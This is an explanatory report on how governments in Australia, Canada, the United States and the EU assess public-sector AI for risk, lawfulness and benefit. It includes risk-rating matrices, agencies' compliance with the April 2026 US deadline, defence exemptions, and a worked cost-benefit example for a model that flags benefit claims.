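# Government AI Assurance: Showing That Public-Sector AI Is Lawful, Beneficial and Working as Intended

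## What government AI assurance is and why governments need it

Government AI assurance is the work a public body does to find out, and show others, whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system and its use deserve trust. It starts before the system handles real cases and continues for as long as the system is in use. The public body might be a tax office or a city council, and the system might be a website chatbot or a statistical model that ranks benefit claims for checking. Officials usually assess a use case, meaning one agency's use of AI for a stated purpose, rather than the software in the abstract. A program that shortens meeting notes becomes a different use case when staff use it to shorten the medical evidence in a disability claim, because omitting a sentence there can cause someone to lose their income.

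### What the word covers

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy and was also taken up in cyber security and quality management, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). Accountants audit a company's books largely for lenders and shareholders, who must decide whether to rely on the accounts without seeing the ledgers. Similarly, in AI assurance, someone makes a claim about a system, someone checks it, and other people, often with no technical training, have to decide how far to rely on the result.

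The UK government defines assurance as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, product or organisation, which in the case of AI is its trustworthiness. Measuring means gathering quantitative or qualitative data on how the system functions. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in a technical standard or a regulator's guideline. Communicating means giving the findings to the people who need them, for example in a report to the official who approves the system or a statement to the public. An agency that tests a system carefully but doesn't share the results has not provided assurance.

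Assurance includes testing, audit and certification, terms that people often use interchangeably. Testing measures how well a system performs by running it on cases with known answers and counting the errors. Staff may learn that a model is right 95% of the time and still not know whether the agency should be using it. An audit compares practice with a standard. A bias audit looks for unfair bias in a system's inputs and outputs, while a compliance audit looks for departures from internal policy, regulation or law. Certification communicates a certifier's finding that a product or an organisation met a set of requirements when it was examined, which gives an agency little information about how the product will behave on the agency's own cases. The UK government also lists formal verification, which often means a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated requirement, though such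 a proof doesn't establish that the requirement is the right one.

The British guidance also makes standards a condition of assurance: "without standards we have advice, not assurance." This is only partly right for public agencies. Shared standards let an outsider compare different checkers' findings. But a benefits agency cannot use a general standard on bias testing to decide how many wrongly flagged claimants to accept, so it has to choose that threshold itself and defend it.

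### The five aims

A compact official statement of what governments want from assurance comes from Australia. On 21 June 2024 the federal, state and territory governments released the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), in which they give assurance five aims:

1. to understand the benefits they expect from AI;
2. to identify risks and apply mitigations;
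3. to ensure lawful use;
4. to understand whether the AI is operating as expected;
5. to demonstrate, through evidence, that the use is safe and responsible.

The governments' framework also describes practices that serve each aim. On benefits, an agency should record the purpose of the use case and the outcome it expects, and ask whether the public clearly gains and whether something other than AI would meet the need. On risk, officials should assess each use individually and reassess it when the project moves to a new phase, such as from testing to deployment. Lawful use includes complying with human rights, discrimination, privacy and administrative law. Agencies should run small pilots, test the system and monitor it continuously to learn whether it operates as expected, and be ready to switch it off quickly if they find a problem they cannot resolve. They should also keep reliable records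 of decisions, tests and data so that people inside and outside the agency can examine what it did.

An agency can meet one of the first four aims and miss another. A translation tool, for example, may be lawful, safe and accurate yet save no one any time. The demand for evidence is different because it applies to all the other aims. An agency can run a beneficial, lawful and accurate system but have no record that proves it, and a court or claimant then cannot distinguish it from an agency whose system is bad.

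The framework leaves detailed rules to each government, which writes its own policy to fit its own law. The governments accept that many AI uses will not need every practice applied in detail.

### Why the need is sharper in government

The pressure on government agencies to check their AI has to come from law, policy and outside scrutiny, because they don't risk losing customers as businesses do. Much of the case for AI assurance in business rests on that risk. The UK government tells firms that assurance can give them a competitive advantage and help them avoid losing customers after a high-profile failure. A borrower who distrusts one bank's credit scoring can try another bank. A person claiming a state benefit has to deal with one agency or go without the money, so the agency keeps its claimants even if bad publicity embarrasses a minister.

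Agencies can also act against people who never asked them for anything, by demanding repayments, opening investigations or turning travellers back at the border. The Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) states that government has "an elevated responsibility to adopt AI safely".

Unlike a company, which may generally do whatever the law does not forbid, a public agency needs a law that empowers it to act. It must also use that power fairly and for the purpose the legislature gave it. Canada's government based its rules for automated decision-making on this principle. The rules cover the use of software, with or without AI, to make all or part of an administrative decision. According to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on the Canadian public service's wiki, their purpose is to keep such decisions compatible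 with transparency, accountability, legality and procedural fairness. If no statute lets an agency make a decision, a court can strike it down even if the prediction behind it was accurate.

Governments also pay for AI with public money, and taxpayers can't take their business elsewhere if a system proves useless. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually known as M-25-21, the White House Office of Management and Budget tells American agencies to seek the best value for the taxpayer. For the most consequential uses, it asks agencies to compare the expected benefit with their existing process and to summarize direct costs and any savings.

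Governments also have a self-interested reason for assurance, since an agency that wants to use AI widely needs the public to tolerate it. In their national framework, Australia's governments cite a 2023 federal report that found public trust in AI was low and described trust as a key to government adoption.

### Three meanings of "operating as intended"

The fourth of the five aims, that a system should operate as expected, is ambiguous. In an invented example, a benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year and overpays 2% of them, so 2,000 claims are overpaid and 98,000 are not. The agency wants a model to flag claims for staff to review.

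An engineer who says a model works as intended usually means that it matches its specification, the written description of what the software should do. For example, the specification might require the software to flag every claim whose estimated chance of overpayment exceeds a set level, and testers can check directly whether it does.

A policy official is more likely to mean that the model serves the government's purpose, which is to pay people the right amount and find errors at a sensible cost. The model can match its specification and still fail to do this. For example, if most of the claims it flags involve overpayments of a few dollars, the government spends more on staff wages than it recovers, and staff don't review the claims with large errors.

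A lawyer wants to know whether the system applies the law correctly. Suppose a benefits statute requires the agency to ignore a housing supplement when it calculates a claimant's income. The people who wrote the software's specification missed this exemption and defined income as every payment on the claimant's record. By following the specification, the software misapplies the law and flags as overpaid a group of people whom the agency paid correctly. It still passes every test, because the testers took their expected answers from the specification.

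Machine learning makes such an error harder to see. The model learns from past claims that staff have labelled overpaid or correct. If staff have wrongly counted the supplement for years, the mistake may appear only in the labels and not in any document, and a model that reproduces the labels accurately will repeat it. A high accuracy score does not reveal the mistake, because accuracy is measured against those same labels. Human review of the flagged claims also offers little protection, since the reviewers share the misreading that produced the labels. Finding the mistake requires someone to check the specification and training data against the statute.

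A system can also do what ministers intended and still be unlawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran on fixed rules and used no machine learning, found debts as ministers wanted, but those debts had no lawful basis.

Australia's national framework puts the operation of AI systems "in accordance with their intended purpose" under reliability and safety, but puts the legality of administrative decisions under contestability, the principle that people should be able to challenge an outcome. If an agency divides the work the same way, with engineers on reliability and a complaints team on contestability, it may find that nobody has checked the system's specification against the law. The US Office of Management and Budget avoids some of this problem by listing lawfulness with efficacy and safety among the risks of AI use.

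### The main instruments and where they stand

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since April 2019, is the oldest of the instruments most relevant here. It requires federal institutions to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a system's risks, and release the results before the system goes into production. They must revise the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. The directive covers decisions that software makes partly or entirely, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the assessment of benefit applications as an example. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed changes. The directive is still the starting point for departments, and the Government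 of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) advises them to learn it before they adopt AI.

The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) released its AI Assurance Framework in March 2022. Australia's national framework describes NSW as the first government in the world to mandate such a framework. The Digital Transformation Agency (2024), the federal body that advises on government technology, calls it "one of the first in the world", a safer claim because Canada had made impact assessments compulsory three years earlier. Under the NSW Government's *AI Assurance Framework* (2022), agencies could skip the assessment for widely available commercial products that they did not customise, such as smartphones. The national working group later used the NSW document as its baseline.

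NSW has revised the scheme twice. It became the AI Assessment Framework in 2024 (Digital NSW, *What's new in the Digital Assurance Framework and AI Assessment Framework*), and the state launched a redesigned version in January 2026 (Pollock, 2026, *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies*). The redesign responded to the burden of the old assessment, which an official in Digital NSW's *AI for public servants* says took 40 hours or more and required specialist help even for low-risk uses. The new assessment starts with 16 questions, scores the answers automatically and takes less than 30 minutes, according to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*. Officials say a second stage still assesses riskier uses in as much depth as before. If so, the 16 answers need to be accurate, because a wrong one could keep a risky use from reaching that stage.

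In August 2026, Digital NSW replaced its AI Ethics Policy with the *NSW AI Operational Policy*, the state's newest rule. Agencies must register every AI use case and apply the assessment framework wherever registration shows it is needed, according to Gliddon (2026) in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*.

The British *Introduction*, published in February 2024, is guidance that explains assurance methods to industry and regulators. It places no duty on government departments. It was meant to be kept up to date, and this report uses it mainly for its definition of assurance.

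Australia's federal government does impose duties through its AI policy, which first took effect on 1 September 2024 and was replaced by version 2.0 on 15 December 2025. The policy applies to federal departments and similar bodies, with exceptions for the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community. Agencies must enter every use case in scope in an internal register, name an accountable owner and, before deployment, complete an impact assessment, which is a documented review of the use case's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). The first of the new requirements began on 15 June 2026 and the rest fall due in December 2026, so there is hardly any record yet of how agencies cope with them.

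In the United States, M-25-21 dates from 3 April 2025, when it replaced a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10. Its strictest demands concern high-impact AI: AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. For each such use, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

1. test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real-world outcomes;
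2. complete an impact assessment, which a reviewer outside the development team examines and an official signs to accept the risk;
3. monitor performance and adverse effects once the system is running;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give affected people a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal;
7. take feedback from users and the public.

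Agencies had 365 days to document these practices and must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Results were mixed when the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Labor said it had all the practices in place, other agencies had moved uses out of the high-impact category, and several large departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had not posted an updated inventory. The Federation of American Scientists attributes this partly to the memorandum's design, which gives each agency more discretion and so makes consistent implementation harder. M-25-21 remains the governing policy, and in August 2026 the federal personnel office issued advice on applying it to hiring, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear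 path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Unlike all of these, the EU AI Act is general legislation, binding on companies as well as public authorities. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and most of its transparency duties since August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems, which include certain uses in employment, education and law enforcement, should also have started in August 2026, but legislators postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the final vote in June 2026, and the amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for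 those inside regulated products. Stand-alone systems already on the market by the 2027 date are exempt unless they are substantially modified, but the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A European agency that installs a high-risk system in early 2027 may therefore run it for three years before the duties apply.

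These instruments also differ on what counts as AI. The Canadian directive covers automated systems of any kind. The Office of Management and Budget excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote, and the new NSW policy excludes deterministic, rules-based processes that do not generate predictions or recommendations for use in decisions. If the benefits agency replaced its model with a fixed formula that marked the same claims as overpaid, a wrongly flagged claimant would notice no difference. The agency would still have to complete an impact assessment in Canada, but the United States would not require any of the seven practices.

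## Rating the risk and deciding which uses need full assurance

Governments cannot examine every AI use in depth, so they sort uses by risk and keep the full set of checks for the riskier ones. If staff wrongly rate a use as low-risk, the mistake is hard to catch later because the use skips most of the testing and review that might have revealed it.

### The Australian tool, step by step

Australia's federal impact assessment tool, published in December 2025, has a short first stage for every use case covered by the AI policy and a longer second stage for those that carry more than a low risk. A team begins by asking whether the policy covers its use case at all. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) lists five criteria, and meeting any one of them is enough:

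1. the use, misuse or failure of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm to people, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups;
2. the AI will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of these;
3. the public may deal directly with the AI, or feel significant effects from its outputs, without a human reviewing them;
4. the AI is designed to use personal, sensitive or security-classified data;
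5. the Digital Transformation Agency has directed agencies to treat the use as an elevated risk.

Grammar checkers and the AI features in internet searches usually meet none of these. The benefits agency's model, which flags possibly overpaid claims for staff to review, meets the second and the fourth. A general-purpose assistant such as Microsoft Copilot is harder to classify because staff use it for many tasks. The Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies either treat such a product as one complex use case, governed according to its riskiest task, or assess each task separately.

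For a use in scope, an assessing officer then rates eight risks: reduced access to government services, unfair discrimination, stereotyping, harm to people or organisations or the environment, loss of privacy, security problems arising from the data, security problems arising from the system itself, and damage to public confidence in the government. For each one the officer chooses a likelihood and a consequence and reads the rating from a matrix. The Digital Transformation Agency published the matrix with the tool's 2024 pilot version. For each likelihood, the table below shows which consequences lead to which rating:

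| If the harm is | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | none | insignificant or minor | moderate and above |
| likely | none | insignificant to moderate | major or severe |
| possible | insignificant | minor or moderate | major or severe |
| unlikely | insignificant or minor | moderate or major | severe only |
| rare | insignificant to moderate | major or severe | none |

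Only six of the 25 combinations of likelihood and consequence are rated low. A "likely" event is rated at least medium even if its consequence is insignificant, so an officer who wants to avoid the longer assessment has a reason to call the event "possible" instead.

The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating. This is stricter than taking an average, under which a model's excellent data security could offset a serious risk of discrimination. However, a use with eight medium risks gets the same overall rating as a use with one medium risk and seven lower ones. Under the guidance, officials who disagree about a rating or are unsure of it should choose the higher one.

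Suppose the benefits agency's model flags 5,000 of the 100,000 claims in a year and 1,500 of those prove to be overpaid. The other 3,500 claimants received the right amount but now face questions about it, and some may lose money by mistake. This seems to fit the guidance's description of moderate harm, "noticeable negative effects on the public". Under the matrix, moderate harm is rated medium if the officer judges it likely and high if the officer judges it almost certain. The agency expects thousands of mistaken flags every year, so "almost certain" is the more accurate answer, and the whole use case is therefore high-risk, whatever the other seven ratings are.

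If all eight risks are low, the assessing officer may recommend stopping there, and an approving officer must review the reasoning and agree. If any risk is medium or high, the assessing officer has three choices:

- complete the full assessment, which covers matters such as fairness, reliability, privacy and accountability in detail;
- change the scope or function of the use until every risk is low;
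- decide not to go ahead.

The benefits agency might take the second course by using the model only to estimate the total overpaid in each region, without flagging anyone's claim.

A high rating also brings duties that a medium one does not. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires an agency to report a high-risk use to its accountable official and place it under a board or senior executive. Once the agency decides to deploy the system, it must tell the Digital Transformation Agency and review the use at least every 12 months. For a medium-risk use, it need only consider whether extra governance would help.

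Agencies must start assessing new use cases by 15 December 2026 and have until 30 April 2027 to deal with those already running. Some were still preparing shortly before the first deadline. The Department of Social Services (DSS), for example, listed its assessment of AI use cases as "in development" in a compliance table with entries dated 1 December 2026.

### How safeguards change the rating

The first-stage ratings describe inherent risk, which is the risk before the agency adds new safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains afterwards. At the end of the full assessment, officials list every risk they rated medium or high, describe the safeguards, explain how these changed the rating and choose an overall residual rating.

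The benefits agency could require a caseworker to check the claimant's full record before changing any payment, and write to claimants so that they have time to respond. Officials might then argue that wrongful loss of money, still a moderate harm, had gone from almost certain to unlikely. This would move the risk from high to medium on the matrix. To rate the risk low, they would have to show that the harm had become rare, or was both unlikely and minor.

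The new rating is a forecast that may be poor. If caseworkers wrongly count the housing supplement as income, as in the mislabelled training set example, they will confirm the model's mistakes. The assessment would then record a large fall in risk even though claimants were hardly any safer.

A worse problem with the 2024 pilot version was that officials had to count planned safeguards as well as existing ones in the first ratings, so a team could avoid the full assessment by promising a safeguard that nobody had built. The pilot version also let teams adjust their risk controls until every rating was low. Under the 2025 guidance, a team has to change the system's purpose or what it does to get every rating to low.

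One loophole remains, because inherent risk assumes that "existing baseline or standard controls" are in place. Suppose two agencies adopt the same model. One agency's caseworkers already check every change to a payment, while the other agency introduces that check along with the model. Only the first agency may count the check when it rates inherent risk, so the two can get different ratings and duties even though they have the same safeguards.

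The guidance on residual ratings sets no level at which an agency must stop, so agencies have to set their own limit. Australia's Department of Finance, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, rules out any use that still carries a medium or high risk after safeguards, and defers deployment when it does not understand the remaining risk well enough. This limit has little effect on the department because it does not use AI for administrative decisions or fraud detection. A benefits agency with the same limit could not run the flagging model in the example, even with a caseworker checking every flag.

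### The American, Canadian and European tests

American agencies decide whether a use is high-impact rather than calculating a level of risk. Under the Office of Management and Budget memorandum, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects, and every such use needs the same seven minimum practices. The memorandum lists 15 categories of presumed high-impact use, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects and decisions about federal employment.

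The benefits agency's model seems to fall within the category that covers fraud detection, penalties and continued eligibility for benefits, but the presumption applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. Whether the model does so is the point most open to dispute. The agency could argue that a caseworker decides each claim and that the model only picks which files to open. A critic could reply that opening a review is itself an action with a significant effect on the claimant. The memorandum somewhat supports the critic, because it allows a use to be found high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons.

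Canada scores risk with a questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, officials answer around 80 questions about the business process, data, system design, algorithm and decision, which takes at least 35 minutes. The tool then displays an impact level and the requirements for that level. The government's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows separate sections for measures that reduce risk through data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

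Under the scoring method that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has published, the answers about risk produce a raw impact score and the answers about safeguards produce a mitigation score. If the mitigation score is below 80% of the maximum available, the raw score stands. At 80% or above, the tool takes 15% off the raw score:

- mitigation below 80%: final score = raw score
- mitigation of 80% or more: final score = 0.85 × raw score

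A system is at Level I, for effects that are brief and reversible, if its final score is up to 25% of the maximum. Level II runs from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV, for irreversible and perpetual effects, from 76% upwards. A raw score of 55% would put the benefits agency's model at Level III. Strong safeguards would lower the score to about 47%, which is Level II, but a mitigation score of 79% would leave the model at Level III. Good safeguards can lower a system by one level at most, so a department cannot use them to bring a very dangerous system down to Level I.

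Canada's method of adding up points has the opposite weakness to Australia's rule, because one grave risk may have little effect on the total if the other answers are reassuring. Many modest risks can together push a system into a higher level, as they should.

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by a list of uses. Its third annex includes AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. The benefits agency's model uses personal data to estimate something about each claimant, so it probably counts as profiling and would be high-risk.

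A public authority must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses most of the high-risk systems on the list. The authority describes how it will use the system and how often, which groups the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs. The assessment doesn't produce a score. Legislators postponed this requirement along with the other high-risk duties, so it applies to stand-alone systems from December 2027.

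### The case for light rules

Supporters of light rules argue that heavy procedures for harmless tools waste public money and delay useful ones. The Office of Management and Budget wants safeguards proportionate to the likely risk of each use, to "reduce redundancy and unnecessary burden", and tells agencies to remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks". The Digital Transformation Agency expects incidental uses of AI to grow and wants its policy to focus on uses that need additional oversight. iTnews reported in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* that the New South Wales Office for AI said the state's redesigned assessment replaced "lengthy, subjective self-assessments". The responsible minister, Jihad Dib, called the framework essential as AI became "business as usual".

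The Department of Finance gives standing approval for low-risk uses, such as drafting routine emails with Copilot. Staff who want to use AI for anything beyond these must complete an impact assessment and register the use.

The argument is convincing for the emails, because the worst result is likely to be a clumsy sentence that the writer can correct before sending. Anything like the 40-hour assessment that New South Wales used to require would be hard to justify. But a light rule is safe only while the use remains what the agency approved. An employee who has permission to draft emails may start asking the same assistant to summarise claimants' medical evidence. The Australian policy requires the agency to check again whether a use is in scope when its purpose or operation changes materially, but someone has to notice the change, and the software itself may not have changed.

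### Who does the rating, and by what measure

In all of these schemes, the people who want to use a system have a large part in rating it. Australia's assessing officer may be a project officer from the business area that is introducing the AI. The approving officer gives a second opinion but usually works for the same agency, with the same budget and deadlines. In the United States, the chief AI officer oversees the high-impact determinations and may overturn a finding that a use is not high-impact, but must also promote the agency's AI goals. An official can do both jobs honestly, but each new high-impact finding makes those goals harder to promote.

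The wording of the scales leaves these officials much discretion over the rating. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* distinguishes "limited instances" of discrimination from "moderate levels" and "significant discrimination", but gives no numbers to separate them. An officer could describe 3,500 mistaken flags as limited, because they affect only 3.5% of claimants, or as significant, because they affect thousands of people. The Digital Transformation Agency calls its examples illustrative, and a single number would not suit both a small grants programme and a national tax system. Each agency could still set numerical thresholds for its own programmes before rating begins.

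The table also mixes the size of a harm with the speed of the response. It describes insignificant discrimination partly as a problem that staff identify and address before it causes harm. A team that trusts its own monitoring can therefore choose a lower consequence rating, even though the inherent risk rating is supposed to exclude new safeguards. The levels for damage to public confidence depend partly on how politicians would see the failure, and at the most severe level a minister expresses a loss of trust in the agency. Because the highest rating decides the outcome, a politically embarrassing system could be high-risk through this rating alone, while a system that harms a small and unpopular group without attracting attention would have to reach that level through the other ratings.

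### Pilots and waivers

An American agency can pilot a high-impact system without following all the minimum practices. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. People should be able to opt in and out "when possible". The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months, so the benefits agency might try its model on 10,000 real claims for half a year and call the pilot limited. Claimants whose payments were stopped by mistake would suffer the same loss as in a full launch.

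Australia's exemption for early experiments is narrower. It covers only work that does not commit the agency to anything, risk harming anyone or create new privacy or security risks. A trial that could affect real payments would not qualify.

Agencies can also avoid the American practices through waivers. A chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must renew the waiver each year and must report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. These conditions make a waiver more visible than a decision that a use is not high-impact, and an agency that waives a practice also admits that the practice applied. An official who decides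 that a use outside the 15 listed categories is not high-impact may not even need to write to the chief AI officer.

### What happened at the American deadline

The results of the US deadline of 3 April 2026 fit this pattern, with few waivers and several changes of category. FedScoop compared the agencies' statements with their updated inventories, the lists of AI uses that most agencies must publish.

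The Department of Veterans Affairs had by far the largest task among the agencies whose numbers FedScoop gave. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage, where the requirements do not apply. These four changes may be the deadline's most useful result, if those systems were not ready. The completed fields are weaker evidence, because a department can report that it tested a system without showing that the test was any good.

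Other agencies reduced their obligations by changing the category of an AI use. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that an AI records management system was no longer high-impact, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft products, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, at its Oak Ridge laboratory. These decisions may be right. An assistant that drafts documents may not be a principal basis for any decision, so calling it high-impact could have been a mistake. But an outsider cannot tell from the category alone whether the agency corrected an error or avoided work, so the published reasons matter.

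Some agencies described their compliance more favorably than their inventories supported. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but the inventory showed that monitoring arrangements were unfinished and nobody had completed an independent review. There was no information about an appeal process for the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses. The General Services Administration reported that it had not had to end any use for non-compliance, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk.

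In the only waiver that FedScoop described, the Department of Energy waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the tool did not need the review because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security's missing update leaves the largest gap in the public record, because its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, under the previous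 administration's memorandum. Agencies therefore cannot convincingly say they lacked warning.

### Defence and intelligence

These schemes leave out many of the uses that could do the most harm. The American memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the high-impact rules. The Department of Defense must apply those rules to its other systems but does not have to list individual uses in a public inventory. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

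Australia's AI policy exempts defence and intelligence bodies, though they may adopt parts of it voluntarily. The exemption includes the intelligence functions of the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025). It can therefore cover AI that officials use on people inside the country.

Governments defend these exclusions partly on grounds of secrecy and partly because defence has its own rules. The US Office of Management and Budget, for example, refers agencies to the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" strategy, which aims to make AI safe and trustworthy. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, a report on how well the Pentagon was carrying out that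 strategy.

The department reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. Its 2022 plan set out 64 pieces of work, with a central office providing guidance and the military services and defence agencies doing most of the implementation. This arrangement depends on the central office having enough staff and the parts of the department talking to one another, and the auditors found problems with both. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the central office had filled only three of its 10 authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), citing the audit, reports that the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that during this gap they had run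 into problems that collaboration would have helped to solve.

The auditors also surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI use each, including automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs. Ten selected cases cannot show how common such gaps are among 378, and a system without a matching requirement may still have gone through ordinary military testing. The uncertainty about monitoring is harder to dismiss, because the respondents' own organisations had chosen to build or use the systems.

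The department's priorities also shifted in January 2026, when a new strategy put speed first and called for AI models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The auditors saw safeguards as compatible with speed, arguing that military personnel would adopt AI faster if they had reason to trust it. The department had made the same argument in 2022. The auditors recommended that the central office define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule and address the staff shortage, and the department agreed. They also suggested that Congress consider requiring the department to carry out AI recommendations from their earlier reports.

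## Showing that an AI use is worth having

To show that an AI system is worth buying, even one rated low risk, an agency has to establish what it would gain from the system and compared with what alternative. In *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) complains that too many American state leaders accept claims about AI's public benefit at face value and start planning how to introduce a system before deciding whether to use one.

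### From the problem to the metric

Officials can avoid this mistake by working through six steps in order:

1. state the problem without mentioning AI;
2. list ways to solve it that do not use AI;
3. measure how well the existing process works;
4. name the people who should benefit and those who might lose;
5. choose metrics that staff can measure after deployment;
6. set a date for checking them.

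Australia's federal guidance covers most of these steps. The Digital Transformation Agency tells officials to describe the problem without saying how they plan to fix it, and gives the example of an agency that receives too many public submissions to consider in detail in time. An official who writes "we need a tool to summarise submissions" has already ruled out hiring more readers or asking people to sort their comments by topic. The guidance notes that non-AI alternatives may be cheaper, safer or more reliable.

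The benefits agency in the running example might say that it overpays 2,000 claims a year and detects fewer than half of those overpayments. It could respond with a clearer application form, more reviewers or a model.

The baseline is the measured performance of the existing process. Agencies often know less about it than they assume, because their records contain only the errors staff caught. To learn that 2,000 claims are overpaid, the benefits agency must check a random sample of all claims, including ones nobody suspected. It should do this before launch, while the old process is still running.

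The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to assess the benefit of a high-impact AI use "as compared to existing agency processes". Agencies can choose which outcomes to compare, such as costs or customer experience. They may support the comparison with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a few paragraphs of description could be enough. They must also schedule periodic reassessments. An agency that buys a writing assistant for its whole staff will usually not have to make the comparison, because such a tool is rarely high-impact. A pilot is a good time to collect figures for a comparison, even when they are not required.

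For the fourth step, the Australian guidance suggests holding a workshop to identify everyone the use might affect, directly or indirectly. The flagging model could benefit taxpayers and claimants whose debts are smaller because staff find errors early. It would harm claimants it wrongly flags. The metrics should measure these effects rather than, for example, the number of claims scored, which shows only that the model is running.

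### The benefits agency's calculation

Suppose staff now choose 3,000 of the 100,000 claims for review and find 900 of the 2,000 overpayments. Two rates describe the proposed model. Its sensitivity, the share of overpaid claims that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of correct claims that it leaves alone, is 95%. If these rates, which the agency must establish by testing, hold in practice, the model flags 6,500 claims:

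- overpaid claims flagged: 80% of 2,000 = 1,600
- correct claims flagged: 5% of 98,000 = 4,900

The agency has set the model to flag more claims here than in the risk-rating example. Despite the 95% figure, only about a quarter of the flagged claims are overpaid, because correct claims outnumber overpaid ones by 49 to 1. Staff currently do slightly better, as 30% of the claims they choose turn out to be overpaid, but the model finds more overpayments in total. Each review costs $100, and each overpayment found recovers $1,500.

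| | Present process | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 3,000 | 6,500 | +3,500 |
| Overpayments found | 900 | 1,600 | +700 |
| Correct claims reviewed | 2,100 | 4,900 | +2,800 |
| Money recovered | $1.35m | $2.40m | +$1.05m |
| Cost of reviews | $0.30m | $0.65m | +$0.35m |
| Recovered money minus review costs | $1.05m | $1.75m | +$0.70m |

The system itself costs $0.40m a year. Suppose also that staff wrongly suspend payments to one in ten of the people whose correct claims they review, and that each suspension costs the claimant $1,000 in late fees, borrowing and other losses. The 2,800 extra reviews of correct claims then lead to 280 extra suspensions, which cost $0.28m:

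$0.70m − $0.40m − $0.28m = $0.02m

A gain of $20,000 is too small to rely on. If sensitivity were 79% instead of 80%, the agency would lose $8,000. If specificity were 94%, it would lose $176,000.

The result also depends on the baseline. A supplier who compared the model with no checking at all could advertise a gain of $0.86m, using the same prices and counting the same harms. Comparing the model with a non-AI alternative could make it look worse. Suppose the agency paid staff to review another 1,500 claims using its present method, and only 20% of these were overpaid because staff had already picked out the most suspicious claims. The agency would recover $0.45m more, spend $0.15m on reviews and cause 120 more wrongful suspensions. The gain would be $0.18m, nine times the gain from the model.

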